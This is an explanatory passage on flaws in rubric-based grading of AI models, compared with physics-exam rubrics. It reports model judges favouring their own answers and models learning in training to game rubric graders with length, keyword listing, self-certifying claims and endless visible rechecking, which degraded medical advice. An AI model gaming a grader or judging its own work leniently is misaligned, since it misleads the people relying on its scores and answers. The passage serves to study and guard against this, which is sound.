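Both quantities are rates, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For GPT-5 on programming tests, the ratio was about 20. Its verdicts were 97% correct overall, but its mistakes in a program's favour were concentrated in its own code. Because a strong model's faulty code might be harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio was still above 7 in three of the four difficulty bands. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, most models' ratios were close to 1.

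HealthBench's medical criteria have no such answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models as the standard. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. The Llama models showed no strong bias toward their own answers. GPT-5 may occasionally have been right when the majority was wrong, so its 4.6-point figure is less certain than the programming result.

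Students don't grade their own physics tests, so those tests have no equivalent of self-preference. Using a panel of models from different developers reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Grading one criterion at a time slightly increased self-preference, although the same procedure reduced the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay study. Self-preference was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault.

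### Length and style

Long answers have an advantage when a rubric mostly rewards mentioning things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from rubrics for medical and science questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true, or penalise unwanted content, carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Longer answers met more of the first kind of criterion but did no better on the second.

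*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the effect of particular edits on the score. In this 2026 paper, the researchers changed a model's answers to 300 medical cases and graded them again with a rubric that adds up points for separate criteria:

| Edit to the answer | Change in score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
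| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Naming one more item earned far more points than giving the most important advice. Including an unnecessary test lost no points because no criterion prohibited it. These results come from one type of rubric and one set of medical cases, but the cause is general. If each criterion earns points separately, an answer can make up for a serious omission with easy additions.

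An answer can also gain points by including a claim that it is correct or satisfies the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses with such claims, whose scores fell when Qwen3-32B graded them again with instructions not to reward the claims. A student could also write "this fully explains the symmetry" on an exam, but students don't usually have thousands of graded attempts from which to learn that such statements raise scores.

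### When the rubric becomes a training reward

When a rubric score serves as a training reward, a small grading error can affect more answers as training continues. If 1% of answers contain a trick that the grader wrongly rewards, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.05, the trick appears in 57% of answers after 100 rounds. In a one-off evaluation, the same error would affect 1% of answers and hardly change the average score.

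Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of growth. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubric scores from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. During training, they also had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same answers with the same rubrics. Whenever the training grader began to mark a criterion as met, they checked whether all three stronger models disagreed.

| | GPT-4o-mini as training grader | GPT-OSS-120B as training grader |
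|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the stronger models before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| New credits that all three stronger models rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that all three stronger models rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | peaked, then lost a quarter of its gain | still rising at the end |

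The rise from 39% to 65% doesn't by itself prove that the model was learning to exploit the grader, because random grading errors make up a larger share of new credits as real improvement slows. Better evidence is that GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the stronger models' scores had levelled off, and that performance on HealthBench declined. These results would have been hard to predict from the 83% agreement on the untrained model's answers.

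In 36% of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. CURrENT's rubric guards against crediting implied points by requiring students to state that the enclosed charge is on the wire's surface.

A better grader can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once, and no people judged these comparisons.

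*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar split with physician-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two scores on HealthBench:

| | Score on rubrics like those used in training | Score on the separate physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training with separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
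| After training with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The trained model's answers were four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Training that shortened the answers by 42% didn't raise the physician score, so length was not the whole explanation.

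Under the grouped criteria in the last row, an answer earns points only if it meets everything in a group and avoids a specified serious fault. CURrENT similarly gives no credit for reasoning attached to a wrong answer. Grouping helped, but the physician score remained well below the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not physicians, applied both sets of criteria, but because it scored the same answers both times, its general leniency can't explain why one score rose and the other fell.

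Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In writing and dialogue, two model judges given no rubric preferred the trained model's answers. In science the judges disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Rubric training may be especially likely to harm medical answers because a single decision, such as whether to call an ambulance, can matter more than everything else in the answer.

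A model's total rubric score can also rise while particular qualities of its answers decline. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided rubric scores into separate dimensions and found that some fell steadily as the total rose. Xie and colleagues found that a model trained on rubric totals kept rewriting and rechecking its work in 48.1% of attempts at competition math problems, often without finishing. The rubrics had rewarded visible checking, whether or not it improved the solution.

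### Teaching to the test

Teachers can also shape students' answers to suit a rubric. Students at Colorado used the word "superposition", which their course materials stressed, far more often than students at Oregon State, but they were no more likely to choose a correct approach. A model can similarly learn to include the terms its grader looks for.

A teacher who prepares students for the CUE still has to teach some electrostatics. Students have limited time and only one or two attempts at the test, and they don't see how the grader judged each sentence. They also have homework and other exams, where empty phrases may not earn credit. A model may be trained only to raise its rubric score, and it can have many thousands of answers graded during training. It can therefore learn one grader's mistakes, which a physics teacher would have no practical way to discover or teach.

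Training also makes earlier checks of the grader out of date. The 36 exams on which Chasteen and Pollock tested the CUE's rubric probably resemble the exams later graders will see, if the course and the students are similar, but a model's answers from before training may look nothing like its answers afterwards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore repeats the check every 20 training steps, using a stronger grader from a different model family and counting the criteria that only the training grader marks as met.
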